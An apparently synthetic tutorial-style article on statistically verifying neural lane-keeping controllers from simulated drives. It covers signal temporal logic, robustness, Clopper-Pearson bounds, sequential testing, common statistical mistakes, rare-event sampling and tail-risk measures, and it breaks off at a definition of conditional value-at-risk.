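# Offline probabilistic verification of learned lane-keeping controllers from trajectory data

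## Learned lane keeping, simulated drives and the definition of a violation

A lane-keeping controller is software that steers a car so that it follows its lane. Many times a second, it takes in measurements of the car's position and heading and outputs a steering angle. Engineers can write such a controller by hand or train a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure fits to examples) to do the job. A trained network is hard to check by reading its numbers, so one practical way to find out how it behaves is to drive it in a simulator many times and study the recordings. Statistical analysis of the recordings can support statements such as "with 99% confidence, at most 0.5% of such drives leave the lane". Offline probabilistic verification means deriving such a statement before the controller goes into use.

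Both "such drives" and "leave the lane" need exact definitions before any counting can start. For *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment that is convenient for working out these definitions. They trained four neural lane-keeping controllers and drove each one 1,000 times through the same double left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. The networks were tiny even for 2022, and some had a single layer of 20 neurons. Their size matters less because the method uses only the recorded drives, not the network's internals.

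### The closed loop

CARLA supplies a reference path through the turn as a series of waypoints. The cross-track error $c_e$ is the car's sideways distance from that path in metres, with a sign indicating the side. If $w$ is the vector from the nearest waypoint to the car, and $\theta_w$ is the angle between $w$ and the line from that waypoint to the next, then $c_e = \|w\|\sin\theta_w$. The orientation error $\theta_e$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the path. In the 2022 study, the car's full state also included the speed $v$, an internal variable $d$ of the speed controller, and the rate $\dot\theta_t$ at which the direction of the path changes. A conventional controller held the speed at about 20 km/h, so the networks controlled only the steering.

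How steering acts on the two errors is easiest to see in a simplified model from an earlier paper on one of the training methods, by Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*. They treated the car as a bicycle with 2.51 m between its axles and wrote $u$ for the tangent of the steering angle:

$$\dot c_e = v\sin\theta_e, \qquad \dot\theta_e = \frac{v}{2.51}\,u - \dot\theta_t .$$

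The 2021 paper defines $\theta_e$ as the car's heading minus the path's, while the 2022 study defines it as the path's heading minus the car's, which flips the sign. The left-hand equation gives the sideways drift of a car that points slightly away from the path. At 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), an orientation error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves the car sideways by 0.55 m per second. The right-hand equation gives the rate at which the orientation error changes, which is the turning caused by steering minus the turning of the path. Steering therefore changes the cross-track error only through the heading, so a car that is off to one side has to point at an angle to the path for a while to get back.

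Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because the steering changes the car's state, which then becomes the controller's next input. Small faults can grow in a closed loop. Suppose a car starts exactly on the path on a straight road, and its controller steers about one degree too far to one side and never corrects itself. By the equations above, the car is half a metre off the path after two seconds and nearly two metres off after four. A controller that reacts to the growing error may cancel the same fault almost at once. Comparing the network's steering with correct steering on a list of stored states cannot distinguish these two cases, so verification has to examine the whole drive. A drive, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of the car's states over one run.

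### Learning to steer from an expert

All four controllers in the 2022 study learned from the PID controller that comes with CARLA. A PID controller is a standard hand-written rule that computes the steering from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The researchers let it drive and stored pairs of states and steering inputs.

Two of the networks were trained by imitation learning, which adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared difference between its output and the expert's steering in each state. One imitation controller received all five components of the state. The other received only the cross-track error, the orientation error and the turning rate of the path, so speed was not an input. This training does not test how a network performs once its own steering determines which states come next. Lindemann and colleagues did not try to correct for this because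 they were interested in checking and comparing controllers.

The other two controllers used a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state whose sign marks the states that count as safe: $h(x)\ge 0$ inside the safe set, $h(x)<0$ outside. A sign alone would not keep a car anywhere, so the definition adds a condition on how $h$ changes. In the version that Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, used for systems with exactly known dynamics $\dot x = f(x)+g(x)u$, every state in the region of interest must allow some input $u$ with

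$$\langle \nabla h(x),\, f(x)+g(x)u\rangle \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes when the car moves from $x$ under the input $u$. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The CARLA experiments used $\alpha(r)=r$, so the condition becomes $\dot h\ge -h$. Deep inside the safe set, where $h$ is large, the car may approach the edge fairly quickly. Closer to the edge it must slow its approach, and on the edge $h$ may not fall at all. Integrating gives $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-t}$, so a car that starts with $h(0)\ge 0$ and always satisfies the condition never leaves the safe set.

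Such an $h$ is hard to find and is learned from the expert's recordings. Training pushes $h$ above a small positive margin on states the expert visited and below a negative margin on a layer of states around them. It also requires the expert's own steering to satisfy the rate condition at the recorded states. The recordings don't need to include crashes. In the CARLA experiments, Lindemann and colleagues built the surrounding layer from the expert's data: an algorithm picked out the points at the edge of the data, 40% of all points, and relabelled them as unsafe. "Unsafe" here therefore means roughly "at the edge of where the expert went", which need not be dangerous. The 2021 paper also adds error terms to the rate condition so that it still holds when the model of the car or the measurement of its state is somewhat wrong.

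Once $h$ exists, the controller solves a small optimisation problem at every step and applies the smallest steering input that satisfies the condition, keeping the wheels straight if that satisfies it. One of the two barrier controllers in the 2022 study received the full state. The other used a second network to estimate the cross-track error from dashboard camera images and received the rest of the state directly.

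The theorem behind barrier functions is a good reason to expect decent behaviour from a controller that uses them, but a thousand test drives are still worth running. The theorem holds if the data cover the state space densely enough and the learned function is smooth enough. According to the 2021 paper, satisfying all the constraints may not be possible in practice, and for neural networks the training procedure replaces them with penalties that the optimiser can trade against each other. On a course that had supplied no training data, one drive under the full-state barrier controller ended in a collision.

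### A drive as a random draw

A trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same steering, so undisturbed runs from the same starting state would all be identical. The randomness in the 2022 study came from outside the network. For each run, the researchers drew the initial cross-track error uniformly between −1 and 1 m and the initial orientation error uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees to either side. During the run, they added normally distributed noise, in a range of ±0.1 radians, to the steering input to represent imperfect actuators.

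A simulated drive follows the recursion $X_{\tau+1}=f(X_\tau,w_\tau)$, where $X_\tau$ is the state at step $\tau$, $w_\tau$ is the random disturbance at that step, and $f$ combines the car's physics, the course, the speed controller and the network in the loop. Because the start and the disturbances are random, the whole sequence $X=(X_0,X_1,\dots)$ is random, with some probability distribution $\mathcal D$. We can't write $\mathcal D$ down, but we don't need to, because the simulator can draw samples from it. If each run starts afresh with new random numbers and the settings stay the same, the recorded drives are independent draws from $\mathcal D$.

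Each drive counts as one independent sample, so a thousand drives give a thousand samples, however often the simulator records the state during each drive. Cross-track error changes little over a fraction of a second, so the hundreds of states in a recording provide far less evidence than hundreds of independent samples would.

In a statement about how often the car leaves its lane, "such drives" therefore means draws from $\mathcal D$, which depends on every choice the experimenters made. A start 23 degrees askew and a metre off the path is difficult for a lane keeper. The same networks would probably have produced fewer violations if the study had started its cars closer to the path. Retraining a network also changes $\mathcal D$, so recordings made with the old weights are draws from a different distribution.

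With the distribution fixed, violations can be studied before the controller is used or during a drive. Offline verification is done before use and estimates the probability that a new drive drawn from $\mathcal D$ breaks a given condition. Runtime verification is done during a drive and uses the states observed so far, $(x_0,\dots,x_t)$, to predict whether that drive, once complete, will break the condition. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, took up the runtime problem for the CARLA lane keepers because the offline study had found drives that broke its conditions. They point out that an engineer may certify a system as safe with probability 0.99 and then observe one of the 1% of drives that are unsafe. They illustrate the difference between the two problems with ten random curves, half of which pass through a required band late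 in the run. Offline, the best available answer is that a curve has a 0.5 probability of passing through the band. After a hundred steps of one curve, it is often possible to predict the rest and answer with much more confidence for that curve.

### Conditions on a whole drive

Both questions require a definite answer, for every trajectory, to whether it breaks a given condition. "The car stays in its lane" is too loose because it doesn't specify how far the car may stray, or whether the first seconds count when the car starts a metre off to the side. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on signals over time. A specification is a condition in such a language that defines correct behaviour for a whole trajectory.

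STL formulas are built from predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the state at one instant, such as $|c_e|\le 2.25$. Formulas combine predicates using "not", "and" and "until", which is restricted to a time interval. Two operators that are easier to use are derived from "until". $F_{[a,b]}\,\phi$, "eventually", is true at time $t$ if $\phi$ is true at some moment between $t+a$ and $t+b$. $G_{[a,b]}\,\phi$, "always", is true at time $t$ if $\phi$ is true at every moment in that span. Time is measured in seconds from the start of the drive.

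The simplest specification in the 2022 study keeps the cross-track error within 2.25 m throughout:

$$\phi_{\text{whole}} := G_{[0,\infty)}\,(|c_e|\le 2.25).$$

A second one has the same threshold but begins only after ten seconds, by which time the effect of the awkward start should have died away:

$$\phi_{\text{late}} := G_{[10,\infty)}\,(|c_e|\le 2.25).$$

Every drive that meets $\phi_{\text{whole}}$ also meets $\phi_{\text{late}}$, and the converse fails. In the study this made a real difference: the full-state barrier controller broke $\phi_{\text{whole}}$ in 13.7% of its drives and $\phi_{\text{late}}$ in none. (The recordings are finite, so "always" in practice runs to the last recorded state.)

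Nesting the operators gives conditions that would be awkward to state otherwise. This one concerns recovery:

$$\phi_{\text{rec}} := G_{[10,\infty)}\big(|c_e|\ge 1.25 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,5]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,(|c_e|\le 1.25)\big).$$

The inner part, $G_{[0,5]}(|c_e|\le1.25)$, holds at a moment if the error stays within 1.25 m for the next five seconds. Putting $F_{[0,5]}$ in front requires such a moment to occur within five seconds. The outer part applies this requirement whenever the error reaches 1.25 m after the first ten seconds. A car that drifts out to 1.5 m may therefore take up to five seconds to return to within 1.25 m, and must then stay there for five more.

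### Robustness

A yes or no for each drive doesn't show by how much the drive met or broke the specification. A drive that peaks at 2.24 m and one that peaks at 0.3 m both meet $\phi_{\text{whole}}$, but most engineers would want to know which of the two their controller tends to produce. STL also defines a numerical measure, the robustness $\rho^\phi(x)$ of a trajectory $x$, which is the margin by which the trajectory meets the specification $\phi$ (positive) or breaks it (negative).

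The margin of a predicate is the distance from the current state to the nearest state at which the predicate's truth value changes. For $|c_e|\le 2.25$ at time $t$, the margin is $2.25-|c_e(t)|$, in metres. The margins of larger conditions follow from those of their parts by taking minima and maxima.

| Condition | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
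| A or B | the larger of the two |
| if A then B | the same as for "(not A) or B" |
| always A, over an interval | the smallest value for A in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | the largest value for A in the interval |

"And" and "always" take the minimum because the weakest part decides whether the whole holds. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. For the condition on the whole drive the rules give

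$$\rho^{\phi_{\text{whole}}}(x)=\min_t\,\big(2.25-|c_e(t)|\big),$$

which is 2.25 m minus the largest cross-track error of the drive. For the recovery condition they give the car two ways to score at each instant, by being within 1.25 m or by getting back there. Take a car that is 1.5 m off at 12 seconds and stays within 1.0 m of the path from 15 to 20 seconds. At 12 seconds the first way yields −0.25 m. The second yields at least +0.25 m, because there is a five-second stretch, starting soon enough, whose worst margin is 1.25 − 1.0. The larger value stands, and the robustness for the drive is the smallest such value over all instants after the tenth second.

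A trajectory meets the specification if its robustness is positive and breaks it if its robustness is negative, while a robustness of exactly zero is inconclusive. The magnitude also has a geometric meaning, which goes back to work by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas in 2009. If the robustness is positive, every trajectory inside a tube around the recorded one, with a radius just under the robustness, also meets the specification. The min and max rules may underestimate how wide the tube could be but never overestimate it, so an assessment based on them is conservative.

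The tube surrounds a recorded curve, so a robustness of 0.5 m does not mean that the car could be pushed 0.5 m sideways without a violation. In a closed loop, the push would change the controller's next input and everything after it, and the resulting drive might leave the tube or end up closer to the path than before. Robustness is also a minimum, so it depends only on the worst instant. A car that sits at 2.35 m for a tenth of a second and one that sits there for a minute both score −0.1 m on $\phi_{\text{whole}}$.

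### A worked trajectory

Here is an invented drive, with the cross-track error given every two seconds (real recordings sample much more often). The car starts 0.9 m to one side, swings wide as it enters the turn, comes back across the path and settles.

| Time (s) | Cross-track error (m) | Margin to 2.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.4 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.65 |
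| 8 | 0.8 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.95 |
| 12 | −0.4 | 1.85 |
| 14 | −1.1 | 1.15 |
| 16 | −0.7 | 1.55 |
| 18 | 0.2 | 2.05 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.15 |

The robustness for $\phi_{\text{whole}}$ is the smallest entry in the right-hand column, −0.15 m, from the fourth second, so the drive breaks the condition by 15 cm. For $\phi_{\text{late}}$ only the rows from ten seconds onward count. Their smallest entry is 1.15 m, at 14 seconds, so the drive meets that condition. It also meets $\phi_{\text{rec}}$, but only vacuously, because the error never reaches 1.25 m after the tenth second and the car never has to recover.

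The same recording is thus a violation or a success depending on which definition was chosen before anyone looked at it. A team that wants to know whether the car copes with a bad start should use $\phi_{\text{whole}}$. A team that cares about settled driving has good reason to use $\phi_{\text{late}}$, as long as it does not present the result as covering the first ten seconds.

### What a condition leaves out

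The 2.25 m threshold deserves some suspicion because Lindemann and colleagues chose it from the expert controller's cross-track error on this turn rather than from a measurement of the road. Ordinary traffic lanes are around 3.5 m wide. If the reference path runs down the middle of such a lane, the centre of a car 2.25 m off the path is half a metre past the lane marking. A drive can therefore satisfy $\phi_{\text{whole}}$ and still leave the lane in the everyday sense, so a bound on the probability of violating $\phi_{\text{whole}}$ does not bound the probability of leaving the lane.

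All three conditions constrain only the cross-track error. A car that weaved continually between 1.2 m on one side of the path and 1.2 m on the other would meet all three and score 1.05 m on $\phi_{\text{whole}}$, even though the ride would be uncomfortable. The conditions do not constrain speed either. The separate speed controller held the car near 20 km/h in every drive, but a recording of a car moving at walking pace would pass if its cross-track error were small. Neither the conditions nor the recorded state includes other traffic, so an obstacle matters only if hitting or avoiding it affects the cross-track error.

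Some of this is easy to repair. Anyone who records sideways acceleration can add a limit on it with an "and", and the 2022 study included a specification on the car's heading. It requires a car that is more than 1.25 m off to turn within two seconds so as to reduce the error, and to keep doing so for one second. But a formula can constrain only what the recording contains, so a condition on the distance to other cars needs simulated drives with other cars in them, and therefore a new distribution $\mathcal D$ and a new set of drives. Mixing units is also a problem. For the heading specification, the rules produce the minimum of a margin in metres and a margin in radians. Its sign is still meaningful, but its size depends on the chosen units, so rescaling one of the signals can change which drive looks worst without changing which drives fail.

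## Bounding the probability of a violation from a set of drives

If a test campaign of $N$ drives produces $k$ violations of a given specification, the fraction $k/N$ estimates the violation probability $p$, the chance that a new drive from $\mathcal D$ breaks the specification. This estimate is nearly useless for a good controller. After 1,000 drives without a violation, it equals zero, even though violations may still be possible. An upper limit on $p$ that accounts for chance variation in the sampled drives is more useful.

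### The exact bound

Suppose first that every drive was clean. If each drive independently breaks the specification with probability $p$, the chance of $N$ clean drives in a row is $(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 1%, a thousand clean drives would be a freak event, with a probability of about 4 in 100,000. With $p$ at 0.1%, they would happen 37% of the time. The usual convention is to take as the upper limit the value $\bar p$ at which the clean record would have had probability $\delta$, a small number fixed in advance:

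$$(1-\bar p)^N=\delta,\qquad \bar p = 1-\delta^{1/N}\approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For 1,000 clean drives, the formula gives an upper bound on the violation probability of 0.30% at 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$) and 0.46% at 99% ($\delta=0.01$). It can also be solved for the number of drives needed to reach a given bound. For example, showing with 99% confidence that at most 0.5% of such drives break the specification requires 919 clean drives.

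With $k$ violations, the same idea applies to the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,\bar p^{\,j}(1-\bar p)^{N-j}=\delta .$$

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published this construction in 1934. Statistical software solves the equation in one call, because $\bar p$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $N-k$. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test learned controllers that a vendor delivers as a sealed program.

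The bound is wrong when it falls below the true $p$. This happens only if the count is so low that, under the true $p$, the probability of a count that low or lower is below $\delta$. Together, all such counts have a probability below $\delta$, so the bound is wrong in at most a fraction $\delta$ of campaigns, whatever the value of $p$ or the physics of the car.

Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler and much cruder alternative. It limits how far the observed fraction is likely to fall below the truth:

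$$P\!\left(p-\frac kN\ge\varepsilon\right)\le e^{-2N\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le \frac kN+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}\ \text{ with confidence } 1-\delta .$$

The table gives upper bounds on the violation probability after 1,000 drives.

| Violations | Exact, 95% | Exact, 99% | Hoeffding, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.46% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.66% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.31% | 5.3% |
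| 25 | 3.47% | 3.90% | 7.3% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same 4.8 percentage points in every row because it does not depend on how rare violations are. The count varies most when $p$ is one half, and the margin is wide enough for that case even when the data rule it out. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that an interval of ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence needs 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with the Clopper-Pearson interval. They advise against using Hoeffding's bound for probabilities. It is still suitable for the average of other quantities with known limits, such as the fraction of a drive that the car spends more than 1.25 m off the path.

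They also warn against the interval in most introductory textbooks, whose upper limit is $k/N$ plus a multiple of the estimated standard error. With no violations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper limit is also zero, however few drives were recorded.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

TheNOTE "with 99% confidence, the violation probability is at most 0.46%" contains two probabilities. The 0.46% bounds the chance of a violation on the next drive, while the 99% applies to the campaign, since another thousand drives could have produced a different bound. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) explains that if someone repeated the validation many times, the bound would hold in at least the stated fraction of the repetitions. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*,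 attribute the confidence level to the finite amount of data.

Strictly, $p$ is a fixed number that the bound either covers or doesn't, so the sentence does not mean there is a 99% chance that this controller's $p$ lies below 0.46%. Assigning a probability to $p$ requires a prior belief about it. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and no violations were recorded, the corresponding upper limit is $1-\delta^{1/(N+1)}$. This is almost the same figure, so the misreading makes little difference in this case.

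Lowering the bound $\bar p$ takes far more data than raising the confidence. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% increases the bound for 1,000 clean drives only from 0.46% to 1.4%, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. Lowering $\bar p$ by a factor of ten takes ten times as many drives. A bound of one in a million, which is reasonable for a car that will make many drives, requires about 3.0 million clean drives at 95% confidence and 4.6 million at 99%. A single violation raises the 95% requirement to about 4.7 million drives. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion.

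### Stopping once the evidence suffices

Fewer than a thousand drives are enough to detect that a controller violates its specification in one drive out of ten. Statistical model checking, a family of methods that simulate a system and test statistically whether it satisfies a temporal-logic formula with a required probability, has long used this fact. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) bases its procedure on the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

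The test compares two values of $p$ with a gap between them. Say a team would be happy with a violation probability of 0.1% and would refuse one of 0.5%. After $m$ drives with $k$ violations it computes how much better the bad value explains the record than the good one:

$$R=\left(\frac{0.005}{0.001}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.995}{0.999}\right)^{m-k}.$$

Each violation multiplies $R$ by 5, and each clean drive reduces it by 0.4%. If the team tolerates a 1% chance of error in either direction, it rejects the controller once $R$ reaches 99, accepts it once $R$ falls to 1/99, and otherwise runs another drive. Three violations within the first 60 drives are enough for rejection. This would take about 22 drives on average at a violation rate of 13.7%, the rate at which the full-state barrier controller broke $\phi_{\text{whole}}$. Acceptance takes 1,146 drives if all are clean, and each violation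 adds about 400.

A plan with a fixed number of drives and the same error rates needs roughly 3,480 drives and allows up to eight violations. The sequential test averages about 1,900 drives for a controller whose true violation rate is 0.1%. Wald's stopping thresholds are approximate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that one of the two error rates may slightly exceed its target, but their sum does not exceed the sum of the targets. If the true rate lies inside the gap, the team has agreed in advance to accept either verdict. Controllers in that region also take the most drives, and a narrower gap requires more of them.

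Budde and colleagues show that it is unsound to compute the exact bound after every drive and stop as soon as it is low enough. Suppose a controller's true violation probability is exactly 0.5%, and a team wants a bound below 0.5% at 99% confidence. The team wrongly gets this bound if the first 919 drives have no violations, which has a probability of 1.0%. If one of those drives has a violation, the team can continue to 1,325 drives and still get the bound if there are no more, which adds 0.6 percentage points. Checking at these two points alone raises the probability of error from 1% to 1.6%, and a team that kept driving indefinitely would eventually get a false certificate with certainty. This mistake is common in software too. Of the ten statistical model checkers that could choose the sample size automatically, Budde and colleagues found only two that used a provably sound method by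 default.

All these tests need drives with well-defined probabilities. Legay and Delahaye point out that simulation cannot handle a system in which some choices have no probability distribution. Whether another driver brakes is such a choice until someone assigns it a probability, and the result then depends on that probability.

### How the conditions fail in practice

The binomial formula assumes that the $N$ drives are independent and come from one distribution, that the controller was fixed beforehand, and that the drives are used to answer only one question. Each of these assumptions is easy to break without noticing.

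The crudest mistake is to enter the number of recorded states as $N$ instead of the number of drives. At 99% confidence, a thousand clean drives with 400 states each then appear to give a bound of 0.001% instead of 0.46%. A subtler mistake is to restart the random number generator with the same seed for every batch of 100 drives. The thousand recordings then contain only 100 different drives, and the correct bound is 4.5%. GS and colleagues guard against such dependence between drives by resetting the simulator to a freshly drawn state for each run and drawing all noise anew.

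Discarding drives that end too early to be judged can make a controller appear to meet a requirement that it violates. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (Younes, 2005) studies verification from a fixed set of recordings and gives an example of this error. A system reaches a goal within 100 time units with a probability of 63%, but the requirement is at least 90%. All 100 recordings stop before time 50, when 39 have reached the goal and 61 are undecided. An analyst who discards the undecided recordings is left with 39 successes out of 39, which looks like strong evidence, and wrongly concludes that the system meets the requirement.

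Suppose the simulator aborts 10 of 1,000 lane-keeping drives and the other 990 are clean. The aborted drives may well be the most erratic ones. Counting all ten as violations is conservative and gives a bound of 2.0% at 99% confidence, more than four times the bound for 1,000 clean drives. GS and colleagues apply a similar rule to learned controllers in general, counting a run as a failure if it breaks a safety limit or does not accomplish its task. Otherwise a controller could avoid all violations by ending every run immediately.

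Tuning a controller on the test drives invalidates the bound because the controller is then no longer independent of the test data. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) therefore counts violations only on samples that were not used in training. Even with separate samples, the bound can fail if a team tests many versions and reports only the best one. Suppose the team trains 100 versions of a network, each with a true violation probability of 0.5%, and tests each on 919 new drives. Each version has a 1% chance of showing no violations, but the chance that at least one of the 100 shows none is 63%, so the stated 99% confidence does not hold if the team reports only that version.

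Some newer methods build verification into training. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train neural controllers for a pole balanced on a cart and for a quadrotor, and check them for a violation probability of at most 1% with 99% confidence. When the check finds a violating scenario, they add it to the training set, retrain the controller, and restart the check on new samples. On the cart, four controllers from standard reinforcement learning broke the limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios, while the controllers trained with this loop passed. Curcio and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the final controller. Restarting with new samples correctly keeps the test data out of training, but it does not remove the effect of repeated attempts. If every attempt has the same 1% error rate, the chance that some unsafe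 version passes grows with the number of attempts. A simple remedy is to divide the error allowance among the attempts, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, and so on.

Comparing controllers on several specifications also raises the chance that at least one statement is wrong. The 2022 CARLA study had four controllers and five specifications, which gives 20 possible statements. If each holds with 95% confidence and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. For a formula that joins $n$ probabilistic conditions with "and", Younes and Simmons give each condition $1/n$ of the total error allowance. Applying the same split to 20 statements with 99% confidence overall gives each $\delta=0.0005$. The bound for 1,000 clean drives rises from 0.46% to 0.76%, and the bound for 25 violations from 3.9% to 4.6%. These increases are modest, and the correction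 holds even though the five specifications share the same drives, because the probability of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate error probabilities.

A team can often avoid the correction. If it wants all five conditions to hold together, it can join them with "and" into one specification and count the drives that break any of them. If it only wants to find the best controller and certify that one, it can choose on the first set of drives and compute a single bound on a second set. A team that checks many conditions on the same drives and then reports only one still needs the correction. The number of statements also grows quickly in automated reports. GS and colleagues compute their bound over a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels, and a ten-by-ten grid produces 100 statements.

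### Reaching rarer violations

Millions of clean drives are out of reach for most teams, so they look for ways to make violations less rare during testing. Importance sampling does this by drawing disturbances from a different, harsher distribution and correcting for the change. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a disturbance $x$ in the distribution of interest and $q(x)$ its density in the harsher one. Each violating drive then counts as $f(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1:

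$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[\text{drive } i \text{ violates}]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q .$$

A hypothetical car violates its specification exactly when a gust from the left, measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution centred on 0, exceeds 4.75. The violation probability is about one in a million. If the gusts are instead drawn from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, half of the drives violate the specification. To correct for this shift, a gust of exactly 4.75 counts as about 1/79,000 of a violation. A thousand such drives give an estimate of the original probability with a standard error of about 7% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 180 million drives for the same precision.

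The saving depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the same car also fails in equally strong gusts from the right. The true probability is then twice as large, but the shifted distribution practically never produces such a gust, so the estimate stays at half the true value and its standard error remains misleadingly small. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) identifies separate failure regions as a source of instability for adaptive methods, which move $q$ towards the failures step by step.

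The method also requires a known density $f$ for the disturbances. The experimenter knows it in a simulator whose noise they programmed, but requiring it for real wind or real sensors is a strong assumption. When there is noise at every time step, the weight of a drive is a product of hundreds of ratios, and a few drives with very large weights can dominate the sum. The binomial bound does not apply to weighted counts. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with finite-sample guarantees and points to Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities, which can handle weighted estimates. Hoeffding's inequality requires a known upper limit on the weights, and a large limit makes the bound loose.

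Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare violation in stages. For a lane keeper, each stage could set a higher threshold for the largest cross-track error in a drive. If one drive in ten exceeds the first threshold, one in ten of those exceeds the second, and so on through six thresholds, the violation probability is one in a million, and each factor is easy to estimate. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, describes a version that learns its traffic scenarios from real-world data. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar techniques and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation. The random walks that generate samples for the later stages also make those samples dependent, so the method normally gives an estimate without an exact bound like Clopper and Pearson's.

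Some teams search for failures without estimating their probability. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated manoeuvre in which another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. One search method trained an agent to choose noise that causes collisions, and 94.6% of its 300 evaluation runs ended in one. A second method, which learns to generate increasingly dangerous but still plausible noise, produced collisions in about 3%. Both methods had first trained on 1,000 runs, so comparing 300 runs with 2,000 somewhat overstates their efficiency, but both found collisions that random testing had missed.

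The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 runs without a collision bound the collision probability at 0.15% with 95% confidence under the chosen noise model. That model is also an assumption. Warner and colleagues set it as an upper limit on permissible sensor error instead of measuring a real sensor, and argue that a sensor within the limit should do at least as well. This is plausible, but smaller errors don't necessarily make driving safer in a closed loop.

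Reports on driving tests often don't clearly distinguish an observed failure rate from an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises works that publish failure rates without any indicator of statistical validity. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an illustrative calculation with 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is 5.1%, which is 1.5 times the observed rate. A comparable bound can't be calculated from a failure search, because its scenarios are selected for being dangerous.

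The search gives engineers cases to study. Warner and colleagues examined nine collisions from the second method. Four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the other five were failures of the planner. A developer can replay those five and repair the fault. The repaired planner is a new controller, so its count of clean drives restarts at zero.

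## Measuring how bad the worst drives are

Two controllers with 25 violations each in 1,000 drives get the same upper bound on the violation probability, 3.9% at 99% confidence. One may have drifted a few centimetres past the limit each time, while the other may have ended up in the oncoming lane. The count can't distinguish them because it includes only whether each drive crossed the limit, not how far.

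Robustness keeps the missing information. Flipping its sign gives a cost for each drive,

$$Z=-\rho^{\phi}(X),$$

which is positive for a violation and negative for a success. For $\phi_{\text{whole}}$, the 2.25 m limit over the whole drive, the cost is the largest cross-track error minus 2.25 m. A drive that peaks at 2.40 m costs 0.15 m, and one that peaks at 1.25 m costs −1 m. Since the drive is random, the cost is random too, and the question becomes how to summarise the bad end of its distribution.

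*STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) proposed measuring risk on the robustness of the whole specification, whereas earlier work had attached probabilities to individual predicates. The difference is large for a lane keeper, because a 1% chance of being past the limit at each instant could mean that 1% of drives are past it the whole time or that most drives are past it briefly.

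### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\beta$ is the smallest cost that at least a fraction $\beta$ of drives do not exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)=\inf\{\alpha : P(Z\le\alpha)\ge\beta\}.$$

If $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}$ is −0.3 m for $\phi_{\text{whole}}$, at least 95% of drives stay 0.3 m or more inside the limit. VaR is at most zero exactly when the violation probability is at most $1-\beta$, and its size also gives the margin in metres.

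VaR still doesn't measure how high costs go beyond the cutoff. Suppose two controllers have the same $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}$ of −0.3 m. In the worst 5% of drives, the first controller's costs are spread evenly from −0.3 to 0.1 m, and the second's from −0.3 to 2.1 m. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over this worst fraction, which is −0.1 m for the first controller and 0.9 m for the second. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of systems to argue that verification should consider the tail as well as the violation probability.

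The general definition of CVaR also covers distributions with jumps:

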